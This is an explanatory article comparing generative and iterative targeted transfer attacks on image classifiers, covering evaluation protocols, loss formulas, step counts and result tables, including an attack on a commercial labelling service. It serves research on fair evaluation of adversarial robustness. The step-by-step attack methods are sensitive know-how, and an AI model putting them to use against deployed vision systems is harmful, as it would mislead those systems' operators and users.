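# Controlled comparisons of generative and iterative targeted transfer attacks

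## The attacks compared and what a fair comparison holds fixed

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. For an image classifier, a neural network that scores every possible label for an image, the alteration is a faint pattern added to the pixels. A pattern made using one network often fools others too. This property, called transferability, lets attackers try to fool a model that they can neither inspect nor query. A targeted transfer attack succeeds only if the unseen network returns a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "fire truck" for a photograph of a dog.

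Some targeted transfer attacks optimise each image separately, while others first train a network or a set of classifiers to do part of the work. Published success rates differ widely, and how much of that difference is due to the methods depends on what else differed between the tests.

### Surrogate, victim and budget

The attacker has full access to one network, the surrogate, including its weights, and can therefore compute its gradients, which show how each score responds to a small change in each pixel. The victim is the network on which the finished image has to work. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this setting from two other kinds of attack on closed models, in which the attacker repeatedly sends trial images to the victim and reads either its scores or its final label. A transfer attack sends no trial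 images, so the victim's operator has no suspicious run of queries to flag, as *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out.

Most studies also use a surrogate and a victim trained on the same dataset, ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The two networks differ only in architecture, and both include the target label. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021) dropped the assumption of shared labels and used related surrogate classes in place of classes that only the victim had. The main comparisons between attack families keep the shared labels, so their success rates apply to the easier case.

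The perturbation budget ε limits how far an attack can change each pixel value. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, ε = 16 allows a change of at most 16 in either direction, about 6% of the range; many papers write this limit as 16/255. The constraint is ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and the norm is the largest change to any single value. The measure of success is the targeted success rate, the share of altered images to which the victim model gives the attacker's label. A wrong label other than the attacker's counts as a failure.

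### Why a chosen label is harder

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the victim model returns any of the 999 wrong labels, but a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the one the attacker chose. According to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, many directions away from the original image, including random ones, lead to some error, while reaching a chosen class takes a specific direction.

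Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, examined the geometry behind this in five ImageNet networks. They computed the direction in which each network's loss changes fastest for each image, and found that these directions were almost at right angles between networks. They then took a two-dimensional slice of image space centred on one photograph, with one axis along the gradient of VGG-16 and the other random, and coloured each point by the label each network gave it. The region where a network still classified the photograph correctly had much the same outline in all five. Farther out the labels differed, even among three networks of the same ResNet design, and no network produced more than 21 of its 1,000 labels across the slice. A perturbation that pushes the photograph out of the surrogate's correct region will therefore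 tend to push it out of the victim's as well, but the two networks may give the result different labels. Because the slice comes from a single photograph, it is more useful as an illustration of the difficulty than as a measurement of it.

### The iterative step and its three standard additions

Let t be the target label and x′ᵢ the altered image after i steps. The attacker picks a loss J(x′, t), a number that falls as the surrogate leans more towards t. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to t; the logit attack uses minus the raw score instead. Starting from x′₀ = x, the attacker repeats one update:

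x′ᵢ₊₁ = Clip( x′ᵢ − α · sign( ∇J(x′ᵢ, t) ) )

The gradient ∇J has one entry for each pixel value. The attack uses only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves by the same step α. Clipping then brings back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the 0 to 255 range. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) used α = 2 and ε = 16, so a pixel value can reach the ε limit in eight steps. In a 300-step run, the attack uses the remaining steps to find a better combination of increases and decreases within the same limits.

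On its own, this loop overfits to the quirks of the surrogate, so the pattern it finds has little effect on other networks. Attackers commonly combine three additions meant to prevent this.

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total of past ones:

gᵢ₊₁ = μ · gᵢ + ∇J(x′ᵢ, t) / ‖∇J(x′ᵢ, t)‖₁

The update then uses sign(gᵢ₊₁). The factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, and dividing each new gradient by the sum of its absolute entries puts every step's gradient on the same scale. Momentum makes the updates steadier, but it has a drawback in targeted attacks. Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, observed that the gradient shrinks as an iterative attack proceeds, and argued that successive updates then become too similar as past gradients accumulate.

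At each step of diverse input (DI), the attacker, with probability p, resizes the current image at random and pads it back out, then computes the surrogate's gradient ∇J( T(x′ᵢ, p), t ), where T is that random operation. These gradients don't consistently reinforce a pattern that works only at one exact scale and position. Translation invariance (TI) has the same aim but uses shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every shift would be slow, so TI approximates the average by blurring a single gradient with a fixed kernel W. The update uses sign( W ∗ ∇J(x′ᵢ, t) ), where ∗ denotes convolution. Zhao, Liu and Larson stress that DI draws new random settings at every step, while TI keeps the same ones throughout.

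### Three families

An iterative attack in the narrow sense consists only of this loop. The attacker needs the surrogate and the image, trains nothing, and runs the whole loop again for each new image. Variants change the loss, or alter the input or the surrogate between steps.

Feature-level attacks use a network's intermediate layers because these respond to features that other networks also learn, while the last layer is the part most specific to that network. The simplest targeted version moves the image's intermediate features towards those of a picture of the target class. In the Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) of 2020, as Zhao, Liu and Larson describe it, the attacker trains a small classifier for each target class at each chosen layer to separate that class from all the others, then runs the ordinary loop with these classifiers in the loss. Ten target classes and four layers would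 require forty classifiers, and training them requires labelled images.

Generator attacks move the optimisation out of the individual image altogether. The attacker trains a network G that takes an image and returns an altered one, using the surrogate as a fixed judge, which the literature calls the discriminator. Unlike in an ordinary generative adversarial network, where both halves learn, only the generator's weights change. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, keep the output within the budget by

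x′ = min( x + ε, max( W ∗ G(x), x − ε ) )

followed by a clip to the valid pixel range, with W again a smoothing kernel. Their method, TTP, trains one generator for each target class and surrogate, so that the surrogate's responses to altered images come to resemble its responses to real images of that class. After training, each new image costs one pass through G. Later work also includes conditional generators, which take the target class as an input and cover several classes with one network.

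The boundaries between types of attack are loose. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) divides targeted attacks into only two types, iterative and generative. Under that division, FDA is iterative because it still optimises each image.

### Two test protocols

Researchers usually test iterative attacks on the ImageNet-compatible set, 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. Each image comes with its true label and one assigned target label, and the targets range widely over the ImageNet classes.

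Naseer and colleagues instead used ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each class. Their 10-Targets protocol uses the same ten target classes as an earlier FDA paper. In the all-source form, the attacker tries to get all 49,950 photographs from outside a target class classified as that class, repeats this for each of the ten targets, and averages the success rates. The subset-source form uses only the 450 photographs from the other nine target classes. A 100-Targets version draws one target at random from each of 100 groups of ten classes.

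Training one generator per class is practical under the 10-Targets protocol because the whole test needs only ten generators, and each then alters tens of thousands of images with little compute. On the ImageNet-compatible set, the attacker would have to train a separate generator for every distinct label among the 1,000 assignments and use each on only a few images. The compute for an iterative attack doesn't depend on the number of target classes, but the all-source test requires 499,500 altered images, or about 150 million gradient steps at 300 steps each. As a compromise, Zhao, Liu and Larson tested both kinds of attack by applying the 10-Targets rule to the 1,000 competition images.

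The protocols also weight the classes differently. Each class makes up a tenth of the score in 10-Targets, so a class that is unusually easy to imitate affects the score far more than it would among hundreds of classes.

### What a comparison has to match

Wang and colleagues advise against comparing attacks across categories because effectiveness varies so much between categories and because attackers can combine methods from several of them. Their objection has some force, since TTP trains on randomly cropped and flipped copies of its images, an approach similar to DI's, and FDA runs on the iterative loop. But checking the claim that generators transfer better requires a comparison across categories. The objection does mean that a gap between two attacks cannot be credited to their categories when the attacks differ in half a dozen other respects.

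The perturbation budget, ε, is the easiest condition to match. A larger ε gives any attack more room, so a method tested at 16/255 will tend to beat one tested at 8/255 even if it is no better. A comparison at a single shared budget can still mislead, because an attack that works by drawing recognisable pieces of the target class may suffer more than others when the budget is smaller. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) sets its main targeted test at 16/255 and recommends against 4/255, where most attacks score close to zero and are hard to tell apart. Perturbations within the same L∞ limit can also differ considerably in visibility, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ask for several measures of image quality as well. Wang and colleagues add that the altered images should be saved in an ordinary file format before the test, because a real attacker delivers a saved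 picture and not an array of fractional pixel values.

If one attack uses a better surrogate than another, the surrogate's contribution is credited to the attack. Matching surrogates by architecture name isn't enough. The widely used torchvision library has issued new ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, so two papers can both report a "ResNet-50" and mean different networks. An attack that uses an ensemble of surrogates should be compared with one that uses the same ensemble. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that tests using only undefended surrogates understate what a transfer attacker can do, particularly against defended victims.

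Victims that resemble the surrogate overstate how well any attack transfers, especially one that overfits to the surrogate's design. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) re-tested 12 attacks on 18 networks of four types, whereas earlier work had mostly used convolutional networks, and the ranking of the attacks changed. Generative and iterative attacks therefore have to be tested on the same victims, and those victims have to be varied enough that their selection does not determine which attack ranks higher.

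A fair comparison also gives every attack the same images and targets. An attack will look stronger if its targets are labels that the surrogate already ranks high for the image, because those are easier to reach. Zhao, Liu and Larson varied the target's rank separately, from the second-ranked label down to the last. Every network in the comparison should also classify the images correctly before the attack, a rule that *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* adopts. Otherwise an attack may be credited or blamed for images that the victim already misclassified.

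Failing to control for convergence is the mistake most likely to disadvantage iterative attacks. Stopping them after 10 or 20 steps is a habit inherited from untargeted work, and it understates their performance when they are compared with a fully trained generator. More steps are not always better, though. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) reports that an untargeted momentum attack transferred best at an intermediate step, and proposes choosing each image's stopping step by what works on all the other images. That choice uses the victim model's outputs, so it shows an attack's potential rather than what an attacker without queries would achieve. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues recommend a simpler and probably safer approach, which is to plot transferability against the number of steps and train generators for enough epochs.

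Giving two attacks equal compute may stop one of them before it converges. Zhao, Liu and Larson see little point in limiting an attacker's steps, since a real attacker would not accept the limit. On that view, an evaluator lets both attacks converge and reports the compute each one used. Counting only the time per image favours the generator because it leaves out training, while dividing the whole training time among a handful of images favours the iterative attack. Compute per step can also differ between attacks of the same family. Some attacks average the gradient over many transformed copies of the image at each step, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found an untargeted case in which such a method beat DI when it used 20 copies and DI used one, but lost when both used 20.

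FDA and TTP need extra data to work, so an experimenter cannot equalise the comparison by removing it. FDA learns from labelled images and TTP from a large pool of source images plus examples of the target class, whereas the plain iterative attack uses only one image. If FDA or TTP performs better, the extra data may be the reason. An experimenter can separate the effect of the data from that of the method by holding the data fixed and changing the training objective, or by letting the iterative attack use the same images in some way.

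Tuning effort is the hardest condition for readers to check. Authors know their own method's settings well but tend to take a rival's from its code, which favours the new method. Naseer and colleagues ran their baselines with the original authors' default settings or implementations. This practice is common and defensible, but defaults chosen for quick untargeted attacks can be poor ones for targeted transfer. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of attacks on commercial vision services, limits its conclusions to the hyperparameters it chose and does not claim to show what each attack could do under others.

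## The 2021 claim that generators far outperform iterative attacks

Naseer and colleagues reported in 2021 that their generator, TTP, with ResNet50 as the surrogate, made DenseNet121 return the chosen label for 81.64% of altered images. The best of the five iterative attacks in the same table reached 19.43%. For another pair of networks, they reported that TTP succeeded 16 times as often as an iterative attack. Later comparisons of generators with iterative attacks mostly test some version of this result. It depends as much on how Naseer and colleagues ran the iterative attacks as on how they trained TTP.

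### How TTP trains a generator

Suppose the attacker wants a generator for "fire truck". Naseer and colleagues used 50,000 random ImageNet training images as the source pool and 1,300 training images of each target class. One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of source images and a random batch of target-class images.
2. Copy the source batch and distort the copy at random, by rotating, cropping and resizing, flipping, shifting the colours or turning the images grey.
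3. Pass the source batch and its distorted copy through the generator.
4. Smooth every output with a 3×3 Gaussian kernel and clip it to within ε of its own input, so that the output for a rotated image stays close to the rotated image.
5. Feed both altered batches and the target-class batch to the surrogate.
6. Compute the loss from the surrogate's responses and update the generator's weights.

The main part of the loss compares the surrogate's responses to the altered and the target-class images. If the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, a response consists of its 1,000 class scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probabilities for the i-th altered image, qᵢ those for the i-th target-class image and N the number of images in the batch. Then

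L = (1/N) Σᵢ [ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ) + KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ) ],  with KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Its value depends on the order in which the two sets are compared, so TTP adds the values for both orders. TTP pairs altered images with target-class images at random, so over many batches the generator can't just match one photograph and has to produce the response that fire trucks typically produce.

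Cross-entropy uses the same 1,000 scores but rewards only the probability of the target label. Given a real photograph of a fire truck, a classifier may also assign some probability to "ambulance" or "tow truck", and TTP's loss measures how closely the altered image's probabilities match that whole distribution.

A second term, L_aug, applies the same formula to the distorted copies. It favours patterns that survive rotation or cropping, on the theory that another network will process the pattern somewhat differently from the surrogate. The third term, L_sim, concerns how images in a batch relate to one another. TTP builds a table of cosine similarities between the surrogate's responses to each altered image and to each altered distorted copy, and a second table for pairs of target-class images. It converts each row to probabilities with a softmax, then adds up the KL divergence between the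 two tables in both directions. The generator minimises the unweighted sum, L + L_aug + L_sim. Naseer and colleagues trained each generator for 20 epochs, or passes through the source pool.

"On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations" argues that earlier attacks transfer badly because they rely on class boundaries, which differ between networks. But in the paper's main experiments, TTP's loss also uses the output layer of a classifier trained on labels, so it doesn't avoid class information altogether. The paper's experiment with MoCo, a method that trains a network on unlabelled images, is a better test of the argument. TTP trained on MoCo's features transferred better than two older generator attacks that used a labelled classifier.

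### The main results

The older generators are GAP (2018) and CDA (2019). GAP trains a generator with cross-entropy. CDA uses a relativistic cross-entropy that compares the surrogate's output for the altered image with its output for the original. Among the iterative attacks, PGD is close to the plain loop, MIM adds momentum, DIM adds diverse input, and DIM-TI adds translation invariance to DIM.

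Po-Trip is the attack that Li and colleagues designed specifically for targeted use. It replaces cross-entropy with a distance in Poincaré space, a curved geometry in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge, to keep the gradient from fading as the attack nears its target. It also adds a triplet term:

max( 0, D(l, t) − D(l, o) + γ )

Here l is the vector of class scores, t is the target label, o is the original label, D is one minus the cosine similarity, and γ is a margin. The term is zero when the scores are closer to the target label than to the original label by at least γ.

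Naseer and colleagues ran all eight attacks at ε = 16 under the all-source 10-Targets protocol. The table gives targeted success rates (%) for five of their surrogate–victim pairs. WRN-50-2 is a wider version of ResNet50.

| Attack | ResNet50 → DenseNet121 | ResNet50 → VGG19 | DenseNet121 → ResNet50 | VGG19 → DenseNet121 | VGG19 → WRN-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.38 | 0.92 | 1.78 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
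| MIM | 3.37 | 1.58 | 2.71 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| DIM | 15.47 | 9.14 | 9.06 | 3.10 | 1.29 |
| DIM-TI | 2.12 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 0.45 |
| Po-Trip | 19.43 | 12.01 | 11.21 | 4.61 | 2.01 |
| GAP | 71.72 | 58.47 | 47.85 | 16.19 | 7.78 |
| CDA | 73.57 | 64.58 | 54.28 | 16.26 | 8.35 |
| TTP | 81.64 | 78.15 | 68.72 | 45.77 | 32.63 |

Every generator beats every iterative attack in every column. VGG19 is a poor surrogate for all eight attacks, and the 16-fold advantage comes from its last column, where TTP scored 32.63% and Po-Trip 2.01%. The same ratio is about four from ResNet50 to DenseNet121. Small improvements to a 2% baseline change the ratio a lot, so the differences in percentage points are a better guide.

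TTP doesn't need ImageNet photographs as its source pool. Naseer and colleagues also trained it on paintings. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, the version trained on paintings transferred slightly better to DenseNet121, at 84.76%, and slightly worse to the other victim models they tested.

Training against several surrogates from one family improved transfer substantially. A generator trained against four VGG networks reached 71.41% on DenseNet121, up from 45.77% with VGG19 alone, and one trained against four ResNets reached 94.39%. Naseer and colleagues suggest that networks in the same family recognise a class by different cues. For "snowmobile", the generator trained on DenseNet121 mostly produced the vehicle's blades, while the one trained on DenseNet169 produced pine trees from the background. They tested only TTP with these ensembles, so the results don't show whether GAP, CDA or an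 iterative attack would gain as much from the same surrogates.

### What the comparison matched and what it left open

All eight attacks used the same budget, surrogates, victims and images. Naseer and colleagues left in the photographs that DenseNet121 misclassifies before any attack, about a quarter of the validation photographs. The five undefended victims are all convolutional networks, and two of them, ResNet152 and WRN-50-2, are close relatives of ResNet50. Naseer and colleagues also found that TTP transfers better to networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, and the VGG19 in the table has it. These choices probably raise the absolute rates. It's less clear that they favour generators over iterative attacks, since Naseer and colleagues observed that similarity between surrogate and victim matters for both.

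The number of steps is a more serious problem. The baselines ran at default settings, and neither the paper nor its appendix gives a step count for any iterative attack. The instructions on Naseer and colleagues' code page cover only training and testing generators.

The baselines probably ran for only a few steps. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced translation invariance, used 10 steps of size 1.6. According to Zhao, Liu and Larson, earlier targeted attacks, including Po-Trip, typically ran for 20 steps or fewer. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) states that untargeted attacks converge in about 10 steps and targeted ones in about 300. If the baselines used their usual defaults, most of them stopped long before converging.

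Success rates on the surrogate, ResNet50, would not have revealed this. Po-Trip fooled it 99.22% of the time and DIM did so 99.01% of the time, so both attacks looked finished to anyone who checked only the surrogate. PGD reached only 93.74%, which is low for a targeted attack with full access to an undefended network. That is consistent with a short run but doesn't prove one.

On 21 December 2020, Zhao, Liu and Larson posted their finding that targeted attacks need many more steps. Naseer and colleagues don't cite it in their paper, which appeared at a conference in October 2021. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) later ran the test again at 20, 100 and 300 steps and got the same result, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) repeats the conclusion that short runs had made targeted transfer look harder than it is. The computation required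 by the all-source protocol also gives experimenters a practical reason to keep runs short.

TTP's advantage also depends on which iterative attacks it is compared with. In an appendix, under the subset-source protocol, Naseer and colleagues tested a combination of two changes to the gradient computation. One gives more weight to gradients that flow through skip connections, the shortcuts around blocks of layers in a ResNet, and the other treats the network as more nearly linear on the backward pass. The combination requires no training and reached 34.5% from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, compared with 18.2% for Po-Trip and 84.4% for TTP. TTP's score is more than four times Po-Trip's but about two and a half times the combination's. The main table omits the combination, and the feature-level attack FDA, which reached 48.3% for the same pair, appears only in the subset-source tables.

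### Why translation invariance made DIM worse

DIM-TI adds one component to DIM that is meant to improve transfer, but it scored only 2.12% from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, compared with 15.47% for DIM. It also did worse than DIM from the other two surrogates. The most likely cause is the size of the smoothing kernel.

Dong and colleagues developed translation invariance to attack defended networks. They had observed that these networks base their decisions on different parts of an image from those that ordinary networks use, so a perturbation that depends closely on the regions the surrogate uses transfers poorly. Blurring the gradient reduces that dependence. They tested kernels from 1×1 to 21×21 against defended victims, found that untargeted success rose until about 15×15 and then levelled off, and used 15×15 in their main experiments. In their appendix, they used 7×7 for ordinary victims,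 which rely on much the same regions as the surrogate.

The default 15×15 kernel blurs away fine detail that both the surrogate and an undefended DenseNet121 would have responded to. Naseer and colleagues don't report which kernel they used, but the default would explain the result, including why DIM-TI reached only 88.91% success on the surrogate. Their generator smooths its output with a 3×3 kernel.

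Results from Zhao, Liu and Larson also suggest that the iterative baselines had room to improve, even without long runs. Their attack combined translation invariance (with a kernel of size 5), diverse input, momentum and ordinary cross-entropy, and reached 26.9% from ResNet50 to DenseNet121 after only 20 steps. They used different images and a much wider range of targets, so the gap between this result and 2.12% doesn't isolate the kernel's effect. At 20 steps, their attack was still far below GAP's 71.72%, so a better kernel alone would not have reversed the ranking.

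### Two claims in one table

Naseer and colleagues' results support two separate claims, that generators beat iterative attacks and that TTP beats earlier generators. TTP's lead over iterative attacks includes both gaps, and their relative size depends on the surrogate. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, CDA, an earlier generator, led the iterative attack Po-Trip by 54 points, and TTP added 8 more. From VGG19 to DenseNet121, CDA led Po-Trip by less than 12 points and TTP led CDA by almost 30.

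Only the comparison with iterative attacks depends on how many steps those attacks ran. Naseer and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that optimising a single image "inherently lacks the ability to model global perturbations", patterns that push many different images towards the same class. That may be right, but the iterative baselines probably stopped after 10 or 20 steps, so the gap could also reflect unfinished optimisation. GAP uses cross-entropy, as DIM does, and still scored 56 points more than DIM from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, so the new loss can't account for that difference. It might come from GAP's training over many images or from running DIM for too few steps.

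The evidence that TTP beats earlier generators is stronger. TTP, GAP and CDA use the same generator architecture, and *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) describes TTP as a follow-up to CDA that replaces a loss that widens a decision gap with one that matches distributions. In the 100-Targets test, which included no iterative attack, TTP's lead over CDA from ResNet50 to DenseNet121 grew to 17 points (77.48% against 60.34%). Too little training of GAP and CDA is also unlikely to explain TTP's lead, because TTP after one epoch outperformed both after 20 on a VGG16 trained on restyled photographs, which is harder to attack.

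It is less certain how much of TTP's lead comes from its loss, because TTP also trains on distorted copies of its images. On that harder VGG16, the matching loss alone had more than twice the success rate of GAP and CDA. On an ordinary VGG16, adding the distorted copies raised TTP's average from 63.5% to 78.8%. The gain varied widely across the ten target classes. "Hippopotamus" rose from 43.9% to 94.9%, which accounts for a third of the average improvement, while "great grey owl" rose only from 56.5% to 56.7%. Since L_sim also needs the distorted copies, removing them may have disabled that term too. Training GAP and CDA with the same distortions would separate the effect of the loss from that of the distortions.

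## The iterative attack run to convergence with a logit loss

Zhao, Liu and Larson (NeurIPS 2021) tested whether earlier experiments had stopped the iterative baselines too early. When they ran iterative attacks for 300 steps, success on victims kept rising long after the point where those experiments had stopped. They also found that with the usual loss, cross-entropy (CE), much of the longer run did little to improve the attack.

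### Twenty steps were too few

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes how one team in the 2017 competition ran 10-step targeted attacks on single networks and found hit rates close to zero on other networks. Zhao, Liu and Larson point out that researchers testing defences had also stopped attacks too early, and that longer attacks later broke several of those defences.

Their main test used the 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images and their assigned targets at ε = 16. Every attack combined momentum, diverse input (DI) and translation invariance (TI) with a small kernel, so only the loss differed. The table lists targeted success rates (%) after 20, 100 and 300 steps for six of the twelve surrogate–victim pairs.

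| Surrogate → victim | CE | Po-Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → DenseNet121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet50 → VGG16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet121 → ResNet50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
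| VGG16 → DenseNet121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 0.8 / 3.1 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |

For transfer from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the three losses have success rates within 3 points of one another after 20 steps. After 300 steps, the logit attack leads CE by 30 points. The extra steps raise CE by about 16 points, so the longer run accounts for only part of the logit attack's improvement.

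This bears on the gap that Naseer and colleagues reported. In their test, GAP, a generator trained with cross-entropy (CE), reached 71.72% from ResNet50 to DenseNet121. The images and targets differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an iterative CE attack still falls well short of GAP after 300 steps, while the logit attack roughly matches it.

More steps helped because the attacks also varied their input. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that, with CE, DI alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or TI alone barely improved on the plain loop. Several of the earlier studies that had called targeted transfer extremely difficult had tried only momentum. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) report that 200 steps of the plain loop with CE succeeded on DenseNet121 for 0.5% of images, compared with 38.2%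 when they added momentum, DI and TI.

Zhao, Liu and Larson chose 300 steps to ensure convergence, but the logit attack may not have fully converged by then. Between steps 100 and 300, its success rate rose by 9 points when transferring from ResNet50 to DenseNet121. The rate from Inception-v3 to DenseNet121 was much lower, but it nearly doubled over the same steps. The published figures may therefore slightly understate what the attack can do.

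In the repeat test in *Logit Margin Matters*, the logit attack averaged 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8% over five runs from ResNet50 to DenseNet121. Repeating the attack rules out a lucky run, but the implementation was based on Zhao, Liu and Larson's code, so a peculiarity of that code could still explain the results.

### Po-Trip's early lead

To compute Po-Trip's loss, Li and colleagues divide the surrogate's class scores by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a vector u. A second vector, v, represents the target label: it has an entry just below one for the target and zeros elsewhere. The main term of the loss is the Poincaré distance between them:

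d(u, v) = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / [ (1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²) ] )

If the target's entry were exactly one, v would lie on the edge of the space and every distance to it would be infinite. Placing v just inside the edge keeps the distance finite, and the gradient still grows as u approaches v. Li and colleagues then add the triplet term with a weight of 0.01.

They tested this loss on six ordinary ImageNet networks, three Inception-type models and three ResNets, using five as surrogates and the sixth as the victim. After 20 steps with DI, Po-Trip averaged 38.0% success on the victims and CE averaged 29.1%. The CE attack succeeded only 81.2% of the time on the surrogates, which suggests that it was far from converged.

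Zhao, Liu and Larson repeated this kind of test with longer runs. After 20 steps, Po-Trip again led CE, averaging 56.8% to CE's 51.6%. After 100 steps, CE reached 87.7% and Po-Trip 84.4%. An evaluator who stopped at 20 steps would therefore have chosen the loss that did worse at 100. The reversal depends on the surrogates, however. With ResNet50 as the only surrogate, Po-Trip still led CE by 12 points on DenseNet121 after 300 steps.

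In the ensemble test, the logit attack averaged a success rate of 88.1% after 100 steps, less than half a percentage point above CE. Each victim's surrogates included models with closely related architectures, so almost any converged attack did well. Zhao, Liu and Larson therefore built a harder test in which no surrogate had the same type of architecture as the victim. The logit attack beat CE and Po-Trip by a wide margin in this test, and Po-Trip sometimes came last.

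They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, with 100 images that it had labelled correctly. They used all four of their networks as surrogates and sent no trial images to the service. An attack succeeded if the target, or a label close to it in meaning, appeared among the labels that the service returned with at least 50% confidence. The logit attack succeeded on 18% of the images, Po-Trip on 8% and CE on 7%. CE and the logit attack each removed the correct label from 51% of the images. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the logit loss helps more with reaching a particular label than with causing an error.

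### Targets that the network ranks low

The choice of target can also reverse the ranking. Zhao, Liu and Larson ordered each image's labels by the scores the network gave them before the attack, then varied the target's position in that order. The table gives targeted success rates (%).

| Target's position | CE | Po-Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| 10th | 76.7 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
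| 200th | 49.7 | 58.4 | 75.0 |
| 500th | 43.1 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| 800th | 37.0 | 49.1 | 65.1 |
| 1000th | 25.1 | 38.2 | 52.8 |

CE is the best of the three losses when the target is the second-ranked label. The logit loss overtakes it by the tenth-ranked label and succeeds more than twice as often on the last. An experiment that used only plausible confusions, such as one breed of dog for another, could therefore have made CE look like the strongest loss. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) uses low-ranked targets and transfer to defended networks as its two hard cases.

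One possible explanation is that CE lowers the scores of labels that compete with the target. If the target is the runner-up, its main competitor is the original label, which the victim probably favours too, so lowering that label's score on the surrogate also helps on the victim. For a distant target, the attack has to build up evidence for a class that the photograph doesn't resemble, which depends more on raising the target's own score.

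### The gradients of the two losses

Let zⱼ be the surrogate's raw score for class j, pⱼ its probability for that class, and p the probability of the target t. The CE loss is

L = −log p = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Its derivative with respect to the target's score is −(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the score of any rival class j is pⱼ. The attacker moves against the gradient, so a CE step raises the target's score with strength 1 − p and lowers each rival's score with strength pⱼ. The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p, which makes it possible to take out a common factor. If qⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − p) is rival j's share of the remaining probability, the direction of the attack in pixel space is

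−∇L_CE = (1 − p) · ( ∇zₜ − Σⱼ≠ₜ qⱼ ∇zⱼ )

The logit loss is −zₜ, so its direction is simply

−∇L_logit = ∇zₜ

Suppose the surrogate gives the target class, "fire truck", a probability of 0.99, "ambulance" 0.007, "tow truck" 0.002 and all other classes 0.001 combined. CE then raises the fire-truck score with strength 0.01 and lowers the ambulance and tow-truck scores with strengths 0.007 and 0.002. The logit loss raises the fire-truck score with strength 1, a hundred times as much, and has no term for the other scores.

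The CE loss itself shows the same saturation. With the rivals' scores fixed, the target's score has to rise by about 2.3 to take p from 0.99 to 0.999. That rise lowers the logit loss by the same amount but the CE loss by only 0.009.

Zhao, Liu and Larson attribute the logit attack's success to this difference in gradient size. They followed both attacks on 100 images and saw the CE loss quickly approach zero, while the logit attack kept raising the target's score. Both attacks achieved perfect results on the surrogate, but the logit attack gave the target label a much higher confidence and rank on the victim. *S⁴ST* (2024) also attributes CE's struggles in targeted attacks to the vanishing gradient.

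### Whether the shrinking gradient explains the gain

The basic attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the factor 1 − p has no effect on a single step unless it makes the entries so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Multiplying every entry by 0.01, for example, doesn't change its sign. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about signed steps.

Momentum could give the factor 1 − p an effect, depending on how the attack accumulates past gradients. The standard formula divides each new gradient by its overall size, which cancels the factor, so late gradients count as much as early ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge this rescaling but object that it ignores how informative each gradient is. In a check on ten images, they found that successive perturbations were still very similar in the last few steps.

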